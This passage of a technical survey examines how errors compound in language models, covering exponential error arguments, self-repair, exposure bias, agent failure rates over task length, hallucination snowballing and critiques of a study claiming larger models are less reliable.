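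There is also evidence that models can be highly consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models gave sensible probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, and to chains of outcomes in which one implies the next. Most models did very well on both. However, these were outcomes of the same event, and a model that considers them together can adjust its probabilities to fit. It can't do this across separate queries, which may be why the November 2026 results look so much worse.

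Asking related questions together, or adjusting the answers afterwards, can remove a contradiction but doesn't show which answer should change. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, scaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.58 and 0.42. But if the 0.7 came from this morning's weather report and the 0.5 from a guess, it would be better to keep the 0.7 and lower the 0.5 to 0.3. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* similarly uses the reasoning behind each forecast to reconcile them.

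### Why consistency does not establish truth

Contradictions put a lower limit on a model's error rate. If a model contradicts itself on 20 per cent of separate pairs of questions, at least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 10 per cent of all its answers are wrong. Consistent answers can all be wrong too, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and denies that Canberra is. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question and to its negation is also consistent, so the bettor has no contradiction to exploit, but its forecasts are useless.

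Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed more with their own work also repeated more medical errors, after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. The errors came from a collection of language model mistakes that physicians had confirmed. In the statistical model, raising the corrected consistency score from 0.5 to 0.7 was associated with about 25 per cent higher odds of repeating an error.

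This is a correlation across only ten models, and it disappears within each one. A model did not make more mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently. Much of the correlation also comes from one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then endorses it. Some of the medical errors are similar, such as sound general advice about an urgent symptom that leaves out a safety warning. The correlation may therefore reflect a tolerance for incomplete answers more than any general danger in being consistent.

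## How the chance of error grows with length

A long proof or program contains thousands of tokens, and one wrong token can be enough to spoil it. The best-known argument that language models must therefore fail at long outputs comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible texts as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

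$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.01, the chance that an answer is still correct is about 37 per cent at 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent at 1,000. Better training lowers *e* but only delays the decline. If *e* is 0.001, the chance still falls to 37 per cent by 1,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable" without a major redesign.

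Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that a model can't correct them.

### Unequal and dependent risks

Most tokens in a text are easy to get right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore gives *k* key tokens one error rate and the remaining tokens another:

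$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

The paper cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. Suppose each of these tokens has a 1 per cent chance of error and the others never fail. A 1,000-token answer then has a 40 per cent chance of being correct. But if these tokens remain 9 per cent of the text, that chance still falls exponentially with length, to about 0.01 per cent at 10,000 tokens.

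The improvement comes entirely from the lower average risk. If the average stays the same, unequal risks make a correct answer slightly less likely. If fifty tokens each have a 2 per cent risk of error and fifty have none, the chance of a correct answer is 36.4 per cent, compared with 36.6 per cent for a hundred tokens at 1 per cent each.

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Errors can depend on one another in two ways, and these have different effects on the formula. An early error may raise the risk of later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple recurrence, in which the probability of failure at step *t* is

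$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the risk at a step with no earlier errors and *c* is the strength of their effect. With $\bar{q}$ at 0.01 and *c* at 0.05, the risk reaches 11 per cent by step 50. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit it to data. Even if it is right, it doesn't change the chance of an answer with no errors at all, because such an answer contains no early error to do the damage. It only makes the flawed answers worse.

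Errors can also depend on one another because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the risk of error is zero on half of all questions and 2 per cent per token on the other half. The average risk on the first token is 1 per cent, as in LeCun's example, but the model answers 57 per cent of questions correctly at 100 tokens and 50 per cent at 1,000. The formula with a single *e* wrongly predicts almost total failure at 1,000 tokens because it applies the average risk to every question, including those with no risk.

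### Errors that a model can repair

Whether a model can repair its errors makes the largest difference to how the chance of error grows with length. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the no-repair assumption, claiming that a model cannot roll back an early error itself. The wrong token stays in the context, but the model can still correct the error in later text.

A two-state model allows for this. At each step, a correct line of work goes wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong one returns to being correct with probability *q*. If $x_t$ is the chance of being in error after *t* steps, then

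$$x_{t+1} = x_t(1-q) + (1-x_t)\,p$$

Starting from a correct state, the solution is

$$x_t = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^t\right]$$

The bracket approaches 1 as the text grows, so the long-run share of time in error is $p/(p+q)$. With *p* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.1, this is about 9 per cent. Setting *q* to zero gives LeCun's formula again. The table shows the percentage chance that the work is in a correct state after a given number of steps, with *p* at 0.01 throughout.

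| Steps | No repair | Repair probability 0.01 | Repair probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 56.6 | 90.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 50.0 | 90.9 |

The chance of never making a mistake is the same in every column. Repair raises the chance of ending in a correct state, which is usually what matters for a final answer. A later correction may not be enough for a proof in which every printed line must be valid.

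LeCun's tree can accommodate corrected mistakes, because his *e* is the chance of leaving the set of correct answers. If a correct answer may include a wrong sum followed by its correction, a model that writes the wrong sum is still within the set. It leaves the set only when it makes a mistake that rules out every acceptable continuation. The formula then holds for those mistakes, but they may be far rarer than mistakes in general, and counting wrong tokens does not give their rate.

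Some mistakes are fatal, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If mistakes occur at 1 per cent of steps and one mistake in a hundred is fatal, the chance of avoiding a fatal one is 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000. This chance still falls exponentially, but it takes a hundred times as many steps to fall as far as it would if every mistake were fatal. Miranda proposes testing whether a model that includes repair fits measured success rates better than $(1-e)^n$ when a verifier, such as a proof-checking program, can reject bad steps. The proposal includes no results.

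### Training on correct histories

A model may be bad at repairing errors because it has had little training in doing so. In the first stage of training, the preceding text is always correct, but in use the model continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, considers it the main objection to such models, because long outputs lead to situations for which their training included no examples of correct behaviour.

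The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *H* steps and is completely lost after the first one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds up the expected losses, following a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\lesssim\; \min(H,\ \epsilon H^2)$$

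The expected loss is the probability that the first mistake happens at step *t*, multiplied by the number of steps it ruins and summed over all steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step, ε, is 0.001, the learner loses on average about 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A learner that recovered after each mistake would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. The loss therefore grows with the square of the length only if the learner never recovers, which LeCun's formula also assumes. That formula gives the chance of a run without mistakes rather than the number of steps lost.

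A learner can do better if it trains on corrections to its own mistakes. In the DAgger method, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the learner acts, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. Its mistakes then grow only in proportion to length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the condition for this improvement. Let μ be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. The total loss grows with μ*H*, where *H* is the length, so it is linear in length if the expert can recover with little added loss. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, μ is as large as *H* and the total loss grows with the square of the length.

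*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists exposure bias among the data problems behind hallucination in language models. Reinforcement learning can reduce exposure bias because it trains the model on its own answers. Attempts that go wrong and then recover also earn a reward, so training can make recovery more common.

DAgger's guarantee does not extend to reinforcement learning, though. Typically, the model receives one score for a whole answer, and no expert marks the right next token after each mistake. The model can learn to repair an error only if it sometimes does so during training. Exposure bias could therefore persist on tasks and lengths that training did not cover.

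*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured exposure bias in a small model that handles images and text, which it trained to imitate a larger one. Using 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens, the paper measured how far the two models' probabilities differed at each token and added up the differences along the response. The total was higher when the small model continued from its own text than when it continued from the correct text, and the gap widened with length. This shows that the extra error persists, but not that it grows, because the gap between the totals would widen even if the extra error per token stayed constant.

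### When training avoids the effect of length

Foster and colleagues also found that the older theory had been too pessimistic about learning from recordings. Let *R* be the largest possible total score for a sequence, *n* the number of recorded sequences, and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the old and new bounds on the loss are

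$$\text{old: } RH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}, \qquad \text{new: } R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

apart from constants and a term for the confidence level. If the score is a single pass or fail for the whole sequence, *R* is 1 and the length disappears from the new bound. If every step earns a point, *R* equals *H* and the loss grows linearly instead of with the square.

The new bound applies to training that maximises the log probability of each recorded step, as language model training does. By the chain rule, these log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. A model that fits the data well enough therefore produces whole sequences like the expert's, including the histories that later steps depend on. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not increase the loss. Their simplified experiments with text gave a similar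 but less clear result.

The bound assumes that one of the candidate models matches the source exactly, which is doubtful for a model of everything on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when none does. They measured the squared Hellinger distance, a standard gap between two probability distributions, over whole sequences. Even if the best candidate is within $\epsilon^2$ of the source, ordinary next-token training can choose one whose distance is of the order of

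$$\min(1,\ \epsilon^2 H)$$

so the error relative to the best candidate can grow in proportion to length. They proved that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. A different method avoids it but takes an impractical amount of computation.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen without exposure bias. One text in *H* consists entirely of ones, and all the others are fair coin flips. The model has a single adjustable number for both kinds of text. The best setting treats every text as fair coin flips and is wrong only on the rare one. But the rare text contains *H* badly predicted tokens, enough to pull the setting towards it, so the model ends up with biased coin flips for every text, however much data it is trained on.

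Jiang and colleagues then found a practical training method that reduces the worst-case growth from *H* to its square root. At 10,000 tokens, that is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also proved, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, that no efficient method can guarantee slower growth if it must return a model of the same kind. Their theorems cover simple models with fixed features and two possible tokens, and describe worst cases, so they don't predict how fast a trained transformer's errors grow.

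### Accumulated error and resets

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates the risk of a new error from the burden of earlier ones. Suppose a program is acceptable if it fails no more than three tests. A line that breaks two tests is tolerable in a clean program but fatal in one that already fails two. Majumdar calls the accumulated distance from the target "drift", which here has nothing to do with a change of view over a conversation. For an output of *L* tokens, the theorem is

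$$P(\text{acceptable}) \leq \gamma(L)\,e^{-\epsilon L}$$

Here ε is a lower limit on the chance that the next token is fatal, even after a perfect start. The factor $\gamma(L)$, which is at most 1, accounts for the further reduction caused by accumulated errors.

The exponential decline depends on the assumption that adding text never brings an output closer to the target. This rules out self-repair, much as LeCun's argument does, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that writes a wrong sum and then corrects it. Paraphrases need not count as errors, because the distance between output and target can measure differences in meaning.

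Majumdar also relates $\gamma(L)$ to how parts of an output depend on one another. Majumdar assumes that most dependence in code is short-range, as between an opening bracket and its closing one, while in a poem one word can affect the whole. The theorem for short-range dependence gives $\gamma(L) \geq e^{-c_1L}$, and the one for long-range dependence gives $\gamma(L) \leq 2e^{-c_2L}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Majumdar takes this as a formal explanation of why code is more robust than poetry.

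The bounds don't establish that difference. Both are exponential in length, and the theorem doesn't require $c_1$ to be smaller than $c_2$. By Majumdar's definitions, $\gamma(L)$ cannot fall below $e^{-L/2}$ for any kind of output, so a bound of the short-range form holds for poems too. The supporting data come from sequences of 32 tokens, too short to include a function that a program defines on its first page and uses on its tenth.

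A third theorem concerns a verifier that inspects the text so far and replaces a faulty start with a correct one. Such resets never lower $\gamma(L)$. For example, with LeCun's numbers, a model with an error rate of 1 per cent would need about 23,000 attempts on average to write 1,000 correct steps in one go. If a perfect verifier checks every ten steps and has the model redo any faulty block, the model needs about 1,106 steps in total. But if the verifier misses one in ten faulty blocks, the finished work is entirely correct only 35 per cent of the time. Majumdar expects verifiers to work better for code than for poetry, because a program can often check the start of a piece of code before the rest is written.

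### Failure rates over longer tasks

Agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths offer a way to test these models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and recorded how long each took a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the results fairly well. An agent then has a half-life *h*, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is

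$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If the risk of failure is constant over time, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a success rate of 50 per cent on tasks of 59 minutes and 80 per cent on tasks of 15 minutes. A constant risk predicts 80 per cent success at 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord saw this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with length. Humans succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks, which implies 6 per cent at 12 hours under a constant risk, but they actually succeeded on more than 20 per cent of tasks of that length.

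In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis had fitted the more flexible curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where *s* sets the time scale and κ shows how the risk changes. A κ of 1 means a constant risk and a lower value a falling one. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

That conclusion does not follow from the curve either. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 8 hours, and the risk of failure is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 58 per cent of one-hour tasks and 45 per cent of two-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour result would predict 34 per cent for two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall only because the tasks have different half-lives. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task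 hazards of AI agents* that a curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task offer a further test of whether the risk is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task does. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of falling risk. For all five of the strongest models in the first data release, the results pointed to rising risk. In the second release, the pattern was less consistent, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

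All of this assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B was given two versions of 100 chains, one with 24 steps and one that continued to 48, and ran each version eight times. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments, including one with gpt-oss-20b on longer chains, also found a drop.

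In one of the experiments with Qwen3-8B, Zhao separated the effect of longer lists of numbers in the prompt from that of asking for more steps. The longer lists lowered success on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, while asking for more steps had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop in success. A longer task can therefore be harder from the start, before the model has made any mistake. In data that record only whether a task succeeded, this can look like a risk of error that rises during the task.

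Risk also rose within the 48-step runs. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B completed the whole chain about 50 percentage points less often than its first 24 steps would predict if the risk were constant. When Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its failure rate returned to about the level of the short version. The fresh start removed both the longer lists and the model's own earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the extra failures.

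## False claims that lead to further false claims within one answer

Snowballing is a cascading error in which a model makes a false claim and then, in the same answer, makes further false claims that build on it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, after asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models tended to answer before explaining. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrote that it is not and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

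Once GPT-4 had written "No", it could not give a true explanation for that answer, because a prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself. It could only take back the answer or invent support for it. Getting the first word right would have been hard, because testing a large number for primality takes many steps in sequence and a transformer does only a limited amount of computation for each token.

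Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 each about primes, flight connections and US senators. More than 95 per cent of the time, both models answered "yes" or "no" before giving an explanation. ChatGPT got 60 per cent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83 per cent. The researchers then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it separately. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of them. For example, when asked whether New Hampshire ever had a senator who had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 named John P. Hale, but it said in a separate conversation that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

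The error rates are less informative, because every number was prime and the correct answer to all the remaining questions was "no". Narayanan and Kapoor found the same flaw in a later test of GPT-4. The flaw also makes the recognition rate for primes weaker evidence, since a model that leans towards "no" would wrongly deny that 9677 is prime and correctly deny that 13 divides it. The senator and flight questions are better evidence, because the models first wrongly answered "yes" and then rejected the claims they had made to support that answer.

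### Why models rarely take back a false start

This happens partly because words in the context make related words more probable, even when those related words are false or irrelevant. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, asked a small open model to continue a text about a singer born in New York. Adding that he had never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York.

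Models also correct their own text less readily than a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and defined the "blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for errors in its own replies than for errors in users' messages. A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages and 28 per cent of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 per cent, which is about the average Tsui found for 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models were able to correct many of these errors but didn't do so without the added word.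 Tsui attributes this to training data. In five collections of ordinary chat examples, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

Tests that use planted errors may overstate how much a model could correct. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. But models also fail to withdraw errors that they can recognise. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), three small open models withdrew between 1.5 and 26 per cent of the wrong answers that they could identify as wrong when asked separately.

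### Reasoning before the answer

Zhang and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60 to 9 per cent and GPT-4's from 83 to 4 per cent. The models now worked through the problem before answering, but snowballing could still begin in their reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the invented one for its route. GPT-4 got 58 questions wrong with the new prompt, and in 55 of them it relied on a claim it rejected when asked separately.

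The step-by-step prompt did not always work. In the version published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues added LLaMA-2-70B, whose average error rate stayed at 67 per cent with the prompt. They also combined three problems into one question, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong even with the prompt, and the researchers again saw them committing to answers too early.

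Recent models are trained to reason before they answer, which helps even with simple facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of factual questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 21 to 28 per cent on one and from 46 to 57 per cent on the other. Some of the gain came from extra computation alone, since replacing the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, also helped. Recalling related facts helped too; for example, listing the first nine kings of Nepal led the model to the tenth. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that when models are trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they have stored but can't state directly.

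But the recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On the harder set, the final answer was correct in 41 per cent of runs whose facts were all true and 26 per cent of runs with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71 and 32 per cent. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them, and the fitted line had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference.

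That slope is weak evidence, because some points come from as few as ten runs, and random noise in the horizontal values would by itself flatten the line. Poor recall in a run could also produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other. Reasoning has removed the forced "yes" or "no" from many answers, but it is still uncertain how much snowballing remains inside the reasoning.

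### Uncertainty after a false claim

Most long answers don't depend on a single conclusion stated at the start. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in biographies and other factual texts written by eleven open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched off. Claude split each answer into claims and checked them, in most tests by searching the web. No human checked a sample of its verdicts.

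Chakrabarti also used a stronger model as a reference, usually the largest in the same family. If the model under test gives a candidate token *x* the probability $p_M(x)$ and the reference gives it $p_O(x)$, their disagreement about that token is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Chakrabarti calls this average the bias and the variance of δ the risk. Together they make up the average squared disagreement:

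$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{risk}$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1 as someone's birthplace, while the reference gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then δ is about −0.1 for Paris and 2.3 for Lyon. The bias is only 0.14, so its square is 0.02, but the variance is 0.52. The two models nearly agree on average, but one time in ten the model will write "Lyon", which the reference gives only a tenth of the probability that the model does.

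Entropy measures the model's own uncertainty and is high when several tokens have similar probabilities. Bias, risk and entropy all rose sharply at the first false claim in an answer. In the four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the rise in entropy halved in less than one token, the rise in bias in about 3 tokens, and the rise in risk in 3.4 to 4.6. Several cities may have similar probabilities before the model names one, but once "Lyon" is in the text, the next few words are easy to predict. The reference model must then continue from a statement to which it assigns low probability, so the two models' predictions continue to differ.

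The extra risk "persists" only in comparison with the entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model made about eight claims in 256 tokens, or about one every 30 tokens. The extra risk has a half-life of 4.4 tokens, so less than 1 per cent of it would remain after 30. A link between false claims that far apart is more likely to come from the earlier claim itself, which stays in the context.

### Later false claims and detectors

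Chakrabarti argues that a detector which reads only the model's own probabilities is blind to risk, because risk has no component that the model can read. The algebra doesn't support this. The variance can be written as

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta] = \mathrm{Var}[\log p_M] + \mathrm{Var}[\log p_O] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\log p_M, \log p_O]$$

and the first term depends on the model alone. Such a detector might miss most of the risk in practice, but only measurements can establish that.

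The paper measures semantic entropy, a detector that draws many answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree in meaning. Higher scores mean more disagreement and a stronger warning. Across four Qwen3 models, scores were 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. The claims that followed another false claim were also nearly four times as numerous, at 10,900 against 2,858.

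A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that later claims may be more obscure. The detector compared each claim with 25 fresh answers and sorted those answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If none of the 25 mentioned an obscure detail, they all fell into the "neither" group and the score was zero, as if they had agreed. Chakrabarti also gives no scores for true claims, so readers can't tell how well the detector separates true claims from false ones.

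*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) offers independent support on a smaller scale. It measured how often a false token gets a higher uncertainty score than a true one, where 50 per cent is chance. The rate was close to 80 per cent for the first token of a false passage and barely above 50 per cent for later tokens. These passages were typically six to eight tokens long, so the finding applies within a single false statement rather than across a chain of them.

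### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti opens the abstract by claiming that bigger language models are less reliable. That claim rests partly on a measure called degradation, the relative rise in the rate of false claims from the start of an answer to its end. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of prompts on many subjects. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the first two.

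| Parameters (billions) | False at start (%) | Degradation (%) | False at end (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0 | 13.9 | 72 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 38.3 | 48.5 | 57 | 19 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 86.6 | 49 | 23 |
| 8 | 21.2 | 96.6 | 42 | 20 |
| 14 | 18.7 | 82.1 | 34 | 15 |
| 32 | 11.1 | 152.8 | 28 | 17 |

The largest model has eleven times the degradation of the smallest, but it makes fewer false claims at every point in the answer. Its error rate at the end is less than half the smallest model's rate at the start. The smallest model's rate starts at 63 per cent, so it could rise by at most 59 per cent before every claim was false, while the largest model's could rise by 800 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter model has the biggest rise in percentage points.

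The advantage of size has exceptions. On the other two sets of prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a slightly lower overall share of supported claims than the 14-billion-parameter one (65 against 67 per cent, and 37 against 42 per cent). In the other two model families, the largest model had the highest share on all three sets.

Chakrabarti's second measure is the relative risk, which compares the chance of a false claim after another false claim with the chance after a true one:

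$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous false})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous true})} \leq \frac{1}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous true})}$$

The limit exists because no probability can exceed 1. For the smallest model, the limit is 1.35. The table covers answers that contained both true and false claims.

| Parameters (billions) | False after true (%) | False after false (%) | Relative risk | Highest possible | Difference (points) |
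|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74 | 80 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 6 |
| 1.7 | 48 | 68 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 4 | 39 | 60 | 1.54 | 2.56 | 21 |
| 8 | 29 | 50 | 1.71 | 3.45 | 21 |

The relative risk rises with each step in model size, but the difference in percentage points hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The odds of a false claim, which have no upper limit, show nearly the same pattern. An earlier false claim multiplies them by 1.4 in the smallest model and by 2.3 to 2.4 in the others. Bigger models make fewer false claims after both true and false ones. Their higher relative risk, which suggests that mistakes spread faster in them, comes mostly from dividing by a smaller number, the rate of false claims after a true claim.

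### Earlier mistakes or harder facts

False claims could also cluster because some facts are harder to get right than others. A model writing a biography may begin with what it knows best and reach less certain details later. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this facts exhaustion and consider it the main reason long answers are less accurate. In GPT-4o's biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at about 500.

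In one test for snowballing, GPT-4o continued biographies after a detail in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, was changed. In the rest of the text, 91.2 per cent of the facts were correct, compared with 90.8 per cent when the first sentence was unchanged. Accuracy did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. When it wrote 200 words on each of two topics instead of 400 on one, the share of correct facts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

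The experiment is good evidence that an early error does not always lead to further errors. But little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, whereas GPT-4's whole explanation depended on its claim that 9677 is not prime. Snowballing probably varies with how much of the later text has to fit the false claim.

Chakrabarti's controls for difficulty are only partial. Restricting the comparison to answers with both true and false claims lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's relative risk from 2.85 to 1.71, so much of the raw figure came from differences between topics. These differences could also explain some of what remains. If half of the answers had a 20 per cent chance of error at each claim and the other half had an 80 per cent chance, with no claim affecting the next, most answers would still contain both true and false claims, and the relative risk across all answers would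 be 2.1.

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter comparison, measuring each claim against the average of its own answer. The correlation between one claim being false and the next being false was about 0.1, and it disappeared for claims further apart. Chakrabarti's differences of about 20 points correspond to a correlation of about 0.2. The stricter comparison may explain why Zhao's correlation is lower, or false claims may lead to further false claims less often in GPT-4o than in the small open models.

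Chakrabarti found a significant rise in false claims within an answer in ten of eleven language models for subjects with a Wikipedia page, and in six of eleven for subjects without one. The statistical model accounts for some answers being harder overall than others, but not for a tendency to put the easiest facts first. Running out of easy facts could also explain the difference between the two groups of subjects, because a language model has few easy facts to start with when it writes about an obscure subject.

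### Reducing the risk while the model writes

The most direct evidence in Chakrabarti's paper comes from changing the token probabilities during writing. The reference model runs alongside and watches for moments when the model gives unusually little probability to the reference's preferred token. For the next two tokens or so, the system then replaces the model's distribution with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}$$

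where μ is the average disagreement. The term with λ penalises tokens whose disagreement is far from the average, and ν keeps the average itself unchanged. The effect is to reduce the spread, in the best settings to about half of its original size.

The intervention cut the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent in six models from three families. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 35 per cent to 13 per cent. Answers stayed the same length and contained about as many claims as before. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, settings meant to increase the spread of false claims brought little or no improvement, so disturbing the text was not enough by itself to reduce the rate. The size of the effect is less certain, because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model afterwards, and four of the six models had only about 20 answers each.

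The method needs the stronger model for every token, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such control could achieve. The method also uses information in the stronger model. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.3, the stronger model may give it one 100 times lower, 0.003, but can't give it one 100 times higher, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The penalty therefore falls mainly on tokens to which the stronger model gives a low probability. This would reduce false claims even if earlier mistakes had no influence on later ones.

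Chakrabarti tested how earlier mistakes influence later claims by intervening only between two consecutive false claims, which prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second ones. However, Chakrabarti selected only cases where the second claim was originally false, and Qwen3-8B follows a false claim with a true one about half the time even without intervention. A random change to the words in between might therefore have prevented as many false claims in that model as the method did (33 to 39 per cent). The paper does not report this comparison.

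## Errors that spread through long tasks, conversations and groups of agents

Finished text rarely shows whether an early mistake caused later ones. Experimenters can test this by inserting mistakes into the history and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and found that models make more errors when the context contains errors they appear to have made. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Unlike in snowballing, the new mistakes need not follow logically from the old ones.

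### Planting errors in the history

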